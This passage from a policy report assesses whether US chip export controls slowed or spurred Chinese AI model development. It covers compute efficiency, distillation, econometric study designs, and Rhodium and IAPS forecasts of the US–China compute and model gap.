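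Other Chinese developers have adopted the same ideas. Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses 3.7 percent of its parameters for each token and DeepSeek's V4-Pro uses 3.1 percent, compared with 5.5 percent for V3. Z.ai's GLM-5 still uses 5.4 percent, but it includes DeepSeek's method of looking up only the relevant earlier tokens. DeepSeek used three times as much pretraining compute for V4-Pro as for V3, so it used efficiency to supplement compute, not replace it.

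### Cheaper answers

Several of these changes make a finished model cheaper to run, which is different from making it cheaper to train. CAISI compared the costs of using V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it found that performed about as well on public tests without costing much more per token. V4 Pro was usually cheaper. On tasks that both models solved, it cost between 53 percent less and 41 percent more than GPT-5.4 mini, depending on the benchmark.

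That is a modest advantage, and it is measured by prices. A company's prices also reflect its profit margin and how badly it wants customers, so they only roughly indicate how much computing an answer takes.

Less careful comparisons have produced much larger claims. In *Ban the H20*, a guest post on ChinaTalk, Somala estimated that R1 cost about 27 times less to run than OpenAI's o1. He argued that a country with a fifteenth of its rival's hardware but a thirtyfold advantage in efficiency could run twice as much AI. The arithmetic is right, but o1 was expensive, so it was a poor measure of what American developers could do. When CAISI compared V4 Pro with a cheap American model, V4 Pro cost about half as much at best. With a twofold advantage, a country with a fifteenth of the hardware could run only about a seventh as much AI as its rival.

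### Did the controls cause the gains?

Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) argued early on, in *Whack-a-Chip*, that Chinese developers were getting around the controls with better software. Their main example was Hunyuan-Large, which Tencent released in November 2024 and trained on H20s, the weakened chips Nvidia could still sell in China. The model matched or beat other open models such as Llama 3.1. They concluded that efficient training had eroded the advantage the controls were meant to protect, and called hardware-based controls futile.

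The techniques that Gupta and colleagues list weaken the argument that export controls made developers more efficient. Hunyuan-Large used a 16-bit number format from Google, Microsoft's DeepSpeed software for dividing a model among chips, and Nvidia's method for letting chips exchange data directly. All of these were available to American companies with better chips. Gupta and colleagues also point out that American university labs use similar techniques because they can't get the best chips either. Scarcity may well encourage efficiency, but export controls are only one source of scarcity. Their paper also puts the H20's performance at three-quarters of the H100's, although its arithmetic speed is less than a sixth of the H100's.

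Part of their forecast has held up, since DeepSeek released V3 and R1 within three months and Chinese models have stayed about six months behind the frontier. But "futile" was too strong. Tencent, their main example, now says that reduced access to advanced computing will hurt its training, and DeepSeek has blamed gaps in V3.2's knowledge on too little training compute.

Kumar and Sahu restated the argument in 2026, writing that Chinese developers chose to optimise for efficiency because they could not easily get Nvidia's chips. Their example, mixture of experts, supports the argument poorly. Google researchers were already building large language models this way in 2017. The design also increases traffic between chips, as Kumar and Sahu acknowledge, and the H800's weakness was its slow links to other chips. A developer designing only around that weakness would have had reason to avoid mixture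 of experts.

DeepSeek's overall progress also looks close to the field's average. GPT-4 scored 125.8 on the ECI in March 2023 with about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The version of V3 that DeepSeek released two years later scored 136.5 with less than a sixth of the compute. At 9 points for each tenfold increase in compute, that is roughly a 90-fold gain in compute efficiency in two years, or between nine- and tenfold a year. Epoch AI's best guess for the whole field is tenfold a year. The sixfold estimate from Ho and colleagues would make DeepSeek somewhat better than average. But the error range of GPT-4's score alone allows anything from five- to 23-fold a year, so the comparison can't show whether DeepSeek improved faster than the field.

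American developers had their own reasons to use compute efficiently. A company that serves hundreds of millions of people saves a great deal if each answer takes less compute, which is why OpenAI sells small versions of its main models. A company with a fixed number of chips can also train a better model if it wastes fewer operations. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b needed about as little compute as the Chinese models of its time.

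*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) looks for a response to the controls in research papers instead of in models. It sorts papers published since 2022 into six topics related to scarce computing, such as compression and more efficient training, and tracks them by country. This can show where researchers put their effort, but not how much compute they saved. The data also cover only nine months before the controls, and interest in large language models grew so fast afterwards that papers on these topics would probably have increased anyway.

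The best evidence that the controls induced innovation is still DeepSeek's own account of the H800. The controls created a specific handicap, and DeepSeek's engineers describe specific methods for working around it. The controls may also have made DeepSeek pursue the larger savings in arithmetic and memory harder or sooner, but nobody has shown that they did. DeepSeek was founded in 2023, so it has no earlier record for comparison.

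### Why the leader keeps its advantage

A tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold if the leader adopts the follower's compute-saving methods. DeepSeek makes its methods easy to adopt by publishing them along with much of its code. In its April 2026 analysis of how followers keep up, Epoch AI concludes that a compute-saving method closes the gap only if it helps the follower much more than the leader.

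Developers with little compute may be more willing to try untested methods, but leading developers can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Many of the biggest advances, including the Transformer and the first reasoning models, came from the companies with the most compute.

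Some efficiency methods even widen the gap between developers with many chips and those with few. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 came from the move to the Transformer and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. Both changes save proportionally more in larger training runs, which are harder for a developer short of chips to carry out. However, the estimate extrapolates from very small experiments.

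Efficiency could still make up for a shortage in some circumstances. A fix for slow links does not help a developer with fast links, so it narrows the gap, but only by as much as the slow links had widened it. A follower that kept a discovery secret would also have an advantage until its rivals worked out the method and completed a new training run, which might take several months. Chinese companies that publish their methods give up most of that lead time.

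Mertens and colleagues find that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of the performance of the best models in their data. Efficiency matters far more below the frontier, where the compute needed for a modest fixed score fell 50-fold among the main developers. This fits the record of Chinese companies, which have built strong models at low cost but trail the leaders by some months.

### Distillation as a rival explanation

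A Chinese model that needed little compute may have gained some of its ability from an American model that needed much more. In the strict form of distillation, a student model learns to match the probability that a stronger teacher model gives to every possible next token. DeepSeek did this when it merged its own specialist models into V4. A developer that uses a rival's commercial service normally sees only the text, not these probabilities, but it can send the rival's model many questions and train its own model on the answers.

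Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using Claude's outputs to improve their own models. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of using outputs from Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3, and of having access to Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips. The Decoder's account includes no reply from Moonshot. Fable 5 came out 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, so its outputs could have contributed only to the last stages of training, though earlier Claude models may have contributed more.

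DeepSeek gave a partial denial in the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, saying it had not deliberately trained V3's base model on another model's outputs. It acknowledged that the web pages in the training data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. If that is accurate, some knowledge passes from one company's models to another's without anyone meaning to copy it, and outsiders would find it hard to tell this from deliberate distillation.

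Distillation can require little data. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1 into another model, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. The latter is 0.3 percent of the text that DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro. Distilled data therefore can't replace pretraining, but it can noticeably improve the later stages of training, when a model learns to reason and carry out tasks.

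How much compute this saves depends on how broadly one tests the student. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller Qwen models:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA (graduate science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
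| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion model kept nearly all of R1's ability on MATH but scored about a third lower than R1 on each of the other two tests. Epoch AI's evidence from broad sets of benchmarks suggests that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, whereas MATH alone would suggest a reduction of orders of magnitude. The open model Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, though distillation was only one of the methods its developers used.

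A several-fold saving from distillation is enough to explain the fourfold advantage that Qwen3 Thinking seems to have over gpt-oss-120b. That doesn't mean Alibaba distilled an American model, and OpenAI may have distilled its own larger models into gpt-oss-120b. But while nobody knows how much each developer relied on a teacher, a low compute figure is poor evidence of a better algorithm, because the student's total leaves out the compute used to train the teacher.

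Epoch AI considers distillation the most convincing explanation of how companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute stay close to them. But distilled models may do well on benchmarks and worse elsewhere, and developers still need their own reinforcement learning to build reliable reasoning. Overall, Epoch AI guesses that followers can't fully make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, though a breakthrough as large as reasoning models could change that.

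The chip controls may have made distillation more attractive to Chinese developers because it saves compute, which they lack. In that case, scarcity changed their behaviour by encouraging them to copy more. The tighter safeguards that American companies introduced in 2026 offer a way to test whether Chinese developers' efficiency came mostly from copying or from their own methods. If it came mostly from their own methods, their next models should need no more compute for a given capability than the earlier trend predicts. If it came mostly from distillation, their next models should either need more compute than that trend predicts or fall further behind.

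## Statistical studies that compare affected and unaffected groups

Economists usually measure a policy's effects by comparing companies it affected with similar companies it did not. Such comparisons suggest that American export controls have shrunk blacklisted Chinese companies and reduced American suppliers' sales. The results on innovation conflict. One study found that Chinese companies filed 41 percent more patents after losing access to American products, and another found that blacklisted companies filed 10 percent fewer. No study has isolated the effect of the chip controls on frontier models, mainly because the controls reached every Chinese developer at once.

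### Difference-in-differences and event studies

Suppose some Chinese developers lost their supply of Nvidia chips while a similar group kept it. The table gives each group's average benchmark score, using invented numbers.

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost the chips | 100 | 112 | +12 |
| Kept the chips | 90 | 110 | +20 |

A simple before-and-after comparison would suggest that losing the chips did no harm, since scores still rose by 12 points. Difference-in-differences uses the other group's change as an estimate of what would have happened anyway:

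effect = (112 − 100) − (110 − 90) = −8 points

The groups can start at different levels, because the calculation uses only changes. But it gives the right answer only under three assumptions.

The calculation is accurate only if the two groups would have followed similar trends without the policy. If the developers that lost their chips would have gained only 15 points without it, the true effect is −3. Developers also must not have reacted before the policy began. If those that later lost their chips rushed to use new ones before the deadline and raised their starting score from 97 to 100, the calculation should have started from 97, and the true effect is −5. Finally, the policy must not have affected the comparison group. If that group gained 4 of its 20 points by hiring engineers from the developers that lost their chips, the true effect is −4.

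Researchers can check the first two assumptions with an event study, which calculates the difference between the groups separately for each period before and after the policy. A difference that stays constant beforehand and changes afterwards supports these assumptions, but it can't prove that the trends would have stayed similar without the policy. In finance, "event study" refers more narrowly to measuring how far a company's share price departs from its normal relationship with the market around an announcement.

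### Two studies of AI

*Hardware Restrictions and AI Competition*, a conference paper from April 2026, comes closest to addressing whether the controls slowed AI development. It evaluates how restrictions on Nvidia's GPUs affected AI benchmark performance. Only a one-sentence overview is available, which reports that performance gains followed successive phases of restrictions and proposes tests of how developers adapted. The overview gives no sample, comparison group or estimate. Scores have risen almost continuously since 2022, so gains after a restriction would be expected whether it slowed Chinese developers, sped them up or had no effect. In the example above, scores rose by 12 points even though the loss of chips did harm.

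Much more detail is available for *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, whose counts of research papers came up earlier. It also includes an event study of GitHub, the website where programmers share code. The researchers counted forks, which are copies of a project that a programmer makes in order to use or change it. They compared projects related to large language models with other projects, and activity they attributed to China with activity they attributed to the United States, in the weeks around four dates:

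- August 9, 2022, when the CHIPS and Science Act became law
- October 7, 2022, the first chip controls
- October 17, 2023, the tighter rule
- December 2, 2024, the restrictions on memory and chipmaking equipment

Compared with the week before each event, the average language-model project gained 0.143 more forks a week from China and 0.012 more from the United States. The researchers also subtracted the China–US difference for projects unrelated to language models, to remove anything that affected all Chinese programmers. For example, the week before the October 2022 rule overlapped with China's National Day holiday, so Chinese activity would probably have risen afterwards even without the rule.

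The weakest part of the study is how it identifies countries. The researchers attributed a fork to China if it happened before 18:00 and to the United States if it happened later. GitHub's public records use Coordinated Universal Time. If the researchers did too, the 18 hours assigned to China include the European working day and the morning in New York. A worldwide surge of interest spread evenly over the day would add three times as many forks to the Chinese group as to the American one. The measured ratio was 12, so such a surge can't easily explain the whole result, but the group is too mixed to represent China.

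The dates are also a problem. The CHIPS Act mainly subsidised American chip manufacturing and did not take chips away from Chinese developers. DeepSeek released its Coder model within weeks of the October 2023 rule and V3 in the same month as the December 2024 rule, and new models can also lead programmers to copy AI projects. Even without these problems, more forks would show that programmers took more interest in open AI software, not whether Chinese companies' frontier models got better or worse.

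### Chinese companies that lost American supplies

Studies that cover Chinese companies in general have larger samples and better comparison groups. Two use the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence, which officials usually refuse. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) covers the finances of listed companies, and *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2025) covers their patents. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a 2007 American rule that restricted sales to China of products with both civilian and military uses.

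| Study | Affected companies | Comparison companies | Change relative to comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albertson and colleagues | 149 on the Entity List | Similar companies from a pool of about 115,000 | Revenue −58%, assets −36%, employees −33% |
| Cao and colleagues | 182 on the Entity List | Companies in the same sector with similar patent histories | Patents −9.9%, or −14.0% adjusted for quality |
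| Liu and colleagues | Importers of 59 restricted product types | Importers of 18 types that officials exempted | R&D spending +49.1%, patents +41.3% |

Albertson and colleagues found that revenue was 35 percent lower after one year and 82 percent lower after five, although the five-year figure comes only from companies listed before 2020. Companies in electronics and computing lost revenue fastest. Solvency, a measure of whether a company can meet its debts, did not change significantly.

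That last result offers limited reassurance because the sample includes only companies with at least three years of accounts after they were added to the list, so a company that collapsed within a year or two would be missing. The researchers found usable data for only about one in eight of the 1,227 Chinese entries on the list. They also say that their results do not cover controls on types of product, such as the chip rules. An AI developer that can't buy an H100 can still buy most other American goods, whereas a listed company can buy very few. The 58 percent loss of revenue is therefore a poor guide to how the chip rules affected DeepSeek or Moonshot.

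The 2007 rule is a better parallel because it restricted particular products for buyers throughout China. In July 2006 officials proposed controlling 77 product types. After public comments and a review, they dropped 18 and controlled the other 59. Liu and colleagues compared companies that had imported at least one of the 59 before 2007 with companies that had imported only types among the 18 dropped. The first group's imports of the controlled products from the United States fell by 89.5 percent, and its imports of them from all countries fell by 55.4 percent, so suppliers elsewhere did not fully replace the lost American supply.

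When choosing which products to exempt, officials considered how useful each one was to the military, how much of it American companies exported, and whether China could buy it elsewhere. Importers of the exempted products may therefore have differed from importers of the controlled products in ways that also affected research. Imports of the controlled products had been rising slightly faster before the rule, perhaps because companies knew of the draft and stocked up.

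Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other ways of choosing comparison companies. The increase in R&D spending was no longer statistically significant in one, and the increase in total patents was no longer significant in the other. Patents related to the controlled products rose significantly in both, so that finding is the most secure.

They also found that such patents more than quadrupled among the Chinese companies that supplied the controlled products. This finding is the closest parallel to Huawei's position today, but the increase amounts to only 0.07 patents per company a year. The researchers had to identify suppliers from tax records for 2014, seven years after the rule. Some companies may have become suppliers after the rule because they had innovated successfully, which would exaggerate the effect.

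### Why findings on innovation differ in sign

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the companies lost. Cao and colleagues found that Chinese companies collaborated less with American inventors after the US added them to the Entity List, and that the fall in patents came mainly from companies with earlier American collaborators. Companies without such ties filed more patents than before. The 2007 rule restricted goods rather than specific companies, so it probably gave American inventors less reason to stop working with Chinese ones. A company that loses access to a product has an incentive to develop a substitute, but it may be less able to do so if it also loses its research partners.

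The studies also count different patents. Liu and colleagues counted applications in China, including utility models, a lesser kind of patent that is easier to obtain. Cao and colleagues excluded utility models, counted filings in other countries too, and gave more weight to often-cited patents. These choices can't explain the whole difference in results, because Liu's team also found an increase when it counted only invention patents that the Chinese authorities eventually granted.

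A third difference is how much the companies already knew. Among listed companies, Cao and colleagues found smaller losses at those with many patents and in sectors where China was close to the American technological frontier. Even studies of the Entity List disagree, and Albertson and colleagues cite several that found more R&D or more patents at listed companies. Whether a study finds a gain or a loss seems to depend on which companies the researchers include and how they measure innovation, and nobody has reconciled the studies using a single dataset.

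The AI chip controls resemble the 2007 rule because they restrict products, and the Entity List because they close off a frontier technology. More innovation under the controls would not necessarily mean faster progress. In the 2007 study, the affected companies spent more on R&D, but their sales still fell by 3.4 percent relative to the comparison group. Some of that research presumably went into replacing things they could previously buy.

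### American suppliers and other countries' exporters

Export controls may also slow the country that imposes them. That would shorten the lag between Chinese and American models without any Chinese progress. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, covers American companies with Chinese customers that the Commerce Department had put on the Entity List or one of two similar lists.

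Across 250 events and 156 suppliers between 2010 and 2022, suppliers' shares fell by an average of 2.5 percent more than expected from 10 days before a listing was announced to 20 days after. The expected change was based on the normal relationship between each supplier's shares and the wider market, estimated from trading between 150 and 50 days before the announcement. The fall came only in the days after the announcements, so investors do not seem to have anticipated the listings. The average supplier lost $857 million of market value, and all of them together lost about $130 billion.

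The researchers also compared suppliers' accounts with those of similar American exporters to China. The suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 percent and their employment by 6.6 percent, but their capital spending did not fall significantly. Because a company can lose sales and keep investing, these results don't establish whether the controls slowed American technology. *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, looked at 30 semiconductor companies and found no effect on their innovation. But the sample came from a leading share index as of September 2024, which would leave out any company that had done badly enough to drop out of the index. Rapid growth in demand for AI chips in those years could also have hidden some harm.

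Neither study measures what happened to American AI developers, and there is no good evidence so far that the controls slowed American models.

The New York Fed study also shows why the comparison groups in other studies may be unreliable. American suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers that were not on any list, and they formed about 60 percent fewer relationships with new Chinese customers. This would have harmed many of the unlisted companies that other studies treat as unaffected, so those studies may underestimate the harm to listed companies. But listed companies also replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones, and that extra business would have helped some of these unlisted companies. Researchers don't know which effect was larger.

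*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's research centre, uses monthly export data on 32 types of semiconductor product from January 2017 to August 2024 and estimates that American controls reduced American chip exports to China by 21 percent. This is direct evidence that the controls affected the supply of chips, although customs categories mix AI chips with other kinds and Nvidia has most of its chips made in Taiwan.

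American exports of chipmaking equipment to China did not change significantly, but other countries' exports rose by an average of 66 percent, with increases of 65 percent for Japan and 139 percent for the European Union. An economist who treated Japan as unaffected by the controls would conclude that they had greatly reduced American sales relative to Japan's, but the difference arose mainly because Chinese buyers had turned to Japan.

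### Why no design isolates the effect on frontier models

The Entity List studies work because officials listed only some companies, and listed them in different years. The chip rules applied to all Chinese developers on the same day, so researchers have no unrestricted Chinese developers to compare them with and would have to compare them with developers in other countries.

With only one affected country, it is hard to tell an effect from chance. Suppose researchers compare China with four other countries that have advanced AI developers. They can test the result by repeating the calculation as if each of the other four in turn were the restricted country. Even if the controls had no effect, China would show the largest slowdown of the five one time in five. To reach the usual standard of one in twenty, researchers would need at least 19 comparison countries, and far fewer than that have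 developers close to the frontier. There are also hardly any benchmark results from before October 2022 with which to check whether the countries were following similar trends.

Several other things changed at about the same time as the controls:

- **ChatGPT.** OpenAI released it on November 30, 2022, less than eight weeks after the first rule. Investment then grew much faster in the United States. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, gives private AI investment in 2024 as $109 billion there and $9.3 billion in China. A comparison of the two countries would attribute the effects of this difference to the controls, although the controls may have caused some of it by making Chinese companies less attractive to investors.
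- **Chinese regulation.** Since 2023 China has required security reviews before companies offer generative AI to the public. Abiri cites a report that a review held back ERNIE Bot, the chatbot of the Chinese search company Baidu, for about six months. That is as long as the whole estimated lag between Chinese and American models in early 2026. The delay affected the release, though, and Baidu could continue to develop the model in the meantime.
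- **Subsidies.** The American CHIPS Act became law two months before the first controls. In May 2024 China announced a $47.5 billion semiconductor fund, its third such round in a decade, according to CSIS's *Collateral Damage*. Chinese targets for replacing foreign chips date from September 2015, as CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* points out, so Chinese chip production was probably already on a different trend from other countries'.

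Shared research also breaks the assumption of no spillover between the two groups. Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, five months after the first rule, and developers around the world built on it. Published methods and distillation spread improvements too. If the controls lead a Chinese company to invent a better method and American companies adopt it, both groups improve and the comparison shows no effect.

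The controls have no clear starting date. Bonnet and colleagues record a first restriction on Nvidia's AI chips in August 2022, two months before the main rule. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, reports that Huawei stockpiled processors and high-bandwidth memory before controls on them took effect. A before-and-after comparison would count the stockpiling as normal supply and then miss some of the shortage, because Huawei could draw on its stock afterwards.

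### What a better study would use

The most promising approach is to compare Chinese developers with each other. ChatGPT's release affected all of them, and they have the same regulators and access to much the same published research, but they get their chips in different ways, so export controls can affect them differently. The Institute for Progress names ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent as buyers of the H20s that Nvidia was about to deliver when the US government restricted the chip in April 2025. The remote-access rule threatens Moonshot, which rents chips abroad, more than a company that trains on its own hardware in China.

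Researchers could measure each developer's exposure to a rule beforehand, as the share of its compute that the rule would cut off, and then estimate:

*score* = *developer* + *month* + *β* × *exposure* × *after*

The *developer* term accounts for lasting differences between companies, and the *month* term for anything that affects them all equally. *After* is 0 before the rule and 1 afterwards, and *β* is the effect on a developer of losing all its compute to the rule. Suppose one developer has an exposure of 0.8 and gains 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index in the year after the rule, while another has an exposure of 0.2 and gains 11. The first gained 3 fewer points with 0.6 more exposure, so *β* is −3 / 0.6, or −5 points. The best score has been rising by 14 points a year, so a loss of 5 points is a delay of about four months.

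This design would also make chance easier to rule out. Eight Chinese developers appear in this report's evidence: Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Z.ai. If four of them were heavily exposed to a rule, they would be one of 70 possible groups of four, so the most extreme result would occur by chance only one time in 70. Eight companies are still too few to detect a small effect, and a single failed training run could change the result.

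Exposure to the remote-access rule isn't random, either. A company that rents a lot of computing abroad may be more ambitious than its rivals, or shorter of money. American developers also tightened their safeguards against distillation shortly before the rule. If the companies most dependent on rented chips were also the most dependent on distillation, researchers could not separate the effects of the two changes. They could instead look for companies that depend heavily on rented chips or distillation, but not both.

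Studies should also measure the number of experiments, the size of training runs and the limits on customers' use, because a chip shortage ought to affect these sooner than benchmark scores. MiniMax and Z.ai already publish their research spending. The H20 is mainly an inference chip, so response times and prices would be more useful measures for it than the quality of the best model.

The main obstacle is that outsiders don't know which chips each developer has. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) suggests the controls may have made Chinese owners more secretive, especially any that use smuggled chips. If the most restricted companies also hide the most about their chips, a study based on public information will underestimate their access and misjudge the effect of losing it. Cloud companies know how much computing they rent to each Chinese developer, and licence applications under the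 remote-access rule may soon give the Commerce Department better data on exposure to the controls than any researcher has had.

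## How well the evidence supports forecasts and policy

Governments can't wait for a study that isolates the effect of the chip controls, so they rely on forecasts. In the most detailed recent one, Rhodium Group projects that the American advantage in compute in 2030 will be between threefold and 17-fold, depending on American policy and Chinese chip production. At the illustrative growth rates used earlier, that would leave Chinese models between five and 14 months behind. Past forecasts about chips have a mixed record, and the boldest forecasts about models were wrong in both directions. Part of the policy dispute is about how much a lead of several months is worth, rather than about forecasts.

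### From chips to months

A full projection has four steps. Analysts first estimate how many chips each country will get. They then convert those chips to a common unit of compute and calculate the ratio between the countries. Next, they estimate how much of that compute the leading developer on each side will use for training. Finally, they convert the ratio between the two developers' training compute into a lag, using assumptions about how fast compute and algorithms improve.

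Errors in the inputs multiply. Suppose four of the inputs could each be wrong by a factor of two. If every error pushes the ratio in the same direction, the final ratio is wrong by a factor of 16. If the errors are independent, some cancel out and the typical combined error is about fourfold. The lag depends on the logarithm of the ratio, which reduces the effect of these errors. But at the illustrative growth rates (fourfold a year for compute, threefold for efficiency), a fourfold error still changes the lag by nearly seven months, which is more than the whole lag measured in early 2026.

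The first step depends heavily on what analysts assume about exports. The Institute for Progress estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much new AI compute as China in 2026 if no American AI chips reached China. If the US government approved exports of the B30A, a Blackwell chip meant for the Chinese market, the ratio would fall below four. If other American companies also sold comparable chips there, China could obtain 1.1 times as much new compute as the United States.

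Blackwell chips stayed off limits but smuggling continued, so neither extreme happened. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so that is enough power for about a million H100s, more than twice ChinaTalk's early 2026 count of smuggled chips.

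Part of their evidence is that China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan records as exports to China. Some of this gap arises because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them. The prices are stronger evidence, because servers arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000, far too much for ordinary servers. If their estimate is right, the American advantage in usable compute is about fourfold instead of fivefold, which changes the predicted lag by only a month at the illustrative rates.

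Even an accurate national ratio is weak evidence about models without the later steps. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, an August 2026 Rhodium report by Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, rated the G7 countries and their partners dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing but level with China in AI models. The models rating overstates China's position, since China lags by about six months, but a large lead in chips has clearly not produced an equally large lead in models.

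### Rhodium's scenarios for 2027 and 2030

In December 2026 Rhodium Group compared how two American policies would affect the compute gap, which it measured as the compute installed in the United States divided by all the compute available to Chinese companies, including rented chips. Under a transactional policy, President Trump lets Chinese companies rent American compute through large American cloud providers, and the gap peaks at sevenfold in 2027 and then falls. Under strict enforcement, the government blocks remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences, which raises the 2027 gap from sixfold to twelvefold.

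A doubling would leave Chinese companies with half the compute they would otherwise have had that year. This is plausible, because rented and smuggled chips made up 52 percent of ChinaTalk's total. But enforcement can end a rental contract much more easily than it can retrieve a smuggled chip already running in China, so halving the total that quickly would also require stopping a lot of new supply.

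By 2030, the result also depends on Chinese chip production. The lags in this table come from applying the illustrative growth rates to Rhodium's ratios.

| American policy | Weak growth in Chinese production | Strong growth in Chinese production |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 5× (8 months) | 3× (5 months) |
| Strict enforcement | 17× (14 months) | 5× (8 months) |

Across all four outcomes, policy matters as much as Chinese production, which Rhodium calls the "dominant variable" in the strict scenario. If American compute in 2030 is set at 100 units in every case, China has about 6 units under strict enforcement and weak production. Either strong production or a switch to the transactional policy raises that to 20, and both together raise it to 33. Each change therefore adds about 14 units, but it affects the ratio of American to Chinese compute more when the other change has not happened.

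The table also shows that the benefit of strict enforcement depends on whether it spurs Chinese production. If production would grow at the same pace under either policy, strict enforcement makes the gap 1.7 to 3.4 times as wide. But if strict enforcement causes production to grow strongly when it would otherwise have stayed weak, the right comparison is between the bottom right and top left of the table, which both show a fivefold gap. Enforcement would then have given the United States a larger advantage in 2027 but not in 2030.

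The lags are rougher estimates than the ratios because they depend on the leading developers' ratio matching the national one and on today's growth rates lasting until 2030. Using Epoch AI's best guesses for those rates (fivefold for compute and tenfold for efficiency) gives a range of three to nine months instead of five to 14. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent policy somewhere between the two, because fear of Chinese retaliation and changes in who has influence at the White House would keep Washington from committing to either.

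Feith testified in *AI American Dream* that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times more powerful than Huawei's best and could be 17 times more powerful by 2027. This is a different measure from the other figure of 17 in this debate. It compares individual chips, and a country can partly make up for weak chips by using more of them.

### The H200 assessment and the chips that never came

When Trump decided to allow H200 sales, Jake Sullivan said "We are literally handing away our advantage". The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) tried to work out how large the effect would be in *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*. IAPS put sales to American customers at a little under two million chips, so the January 2026 rule's 50 percent cap gave a limit of about 890,000 for China. It reached several conclusions:

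- At the limit, China's processing power would rise by more than 250 percent over its projected 2026 baseline.
- With 280,000 H200s, DeepSeek would match xAI's Colossus 2 data centre as it stood in March 2026.
- With 100,000 H200s, DeepSeek could in theory serve more than 800 million users a month.

The size of the first effect depends on the baseline. If 890,000 chips are a 250 percent increase, the baseline is about 360,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk counted 2.8 million available to Chinese developers in early 2026. Adding 890,000 to that would have been a 31 percent increase, which at the illustrative rates shortens the lag by a little over a month. The effect on one company could have been much greater, so the comparison with Colossus 2 is more informative than the national percentage. But by November Colossus 2 had grown to about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, and even the full 890,000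 chips would no longer have matched it.

The estimate of 800 million users implies 8,000 users per chip. It is based on the number of tokens a chip can produce, so it doesn't account for how unevenly people use a service or for the chips a company needs for research.

The assumption that the chips would arrive proved wrong. Washington had approved the sale of about 879,000 chips by May, almost exactly the limit IAPS had calculated. But on April 22, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said Nvidia had sold no H200s to China because Beijing had not let companies buy them, according to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*. Few have arrived since. IAPS had described what the rule allowed, and its estimates may still be useful if Beijing lets companies buy the chips.

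IAPS also argued that nobody can keep chips in China away from the military, because the People's Liberation Army already seeks tools built on DeepSeek's models and American exporters can't inspect how buyers use the hardware. This objection doesn't depend on how much the sales would shorten the lag.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Early assessments overstated the damage. Chow (2026) recalls in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that some experts put the American lead at three years or more around the time of the first controls. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) quotes press reports that the Biden restrictions had "hobbled" China's chip industry and that earlier sanctions had left Huawei "crippled". Epoch AI has since found no lag in models longer than 14 months, and Huawei now makes most of China's AI chips. The press was closer to the truth about chips than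 the experts were about models, because Chinese chipmakers remain years behind. Scharre's 2024 estimate of a two- to three-year lag can't be checked against what happened, because it assumed perfect controls.

After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, some commentators overstated the case against export controls. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls "may actually be accelerating" China's progress. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* described a related argument, that DeepSeek's efficiency had disproved the idea that a frontier developer needs huge amounts of advanced hardware. DeepSeek then took 16 months to release its next flagship and used three times as much compute to pretrain it, and CAISI still found the model eight months behind. DeepSeek might have been further behind without the controls, so this doesn't refute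 Brookings, but there is no sign that the controls accelerated China's progress.

In May 2025, RAND found that Chinese models were closing the gap and said the controls "may eventually bite harder" as training clusters grew. The warnings from Tencent and Moonshot in November 2026 fit that prediction, but almost any outcome would have fit it because RAND gave no date.

Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, was more cautious in AI Frontiers that July. He thought the gap might grow over the next year or two, but that the record since 2022 suggested otherwise. Seventeen months later, the gap has changed little.

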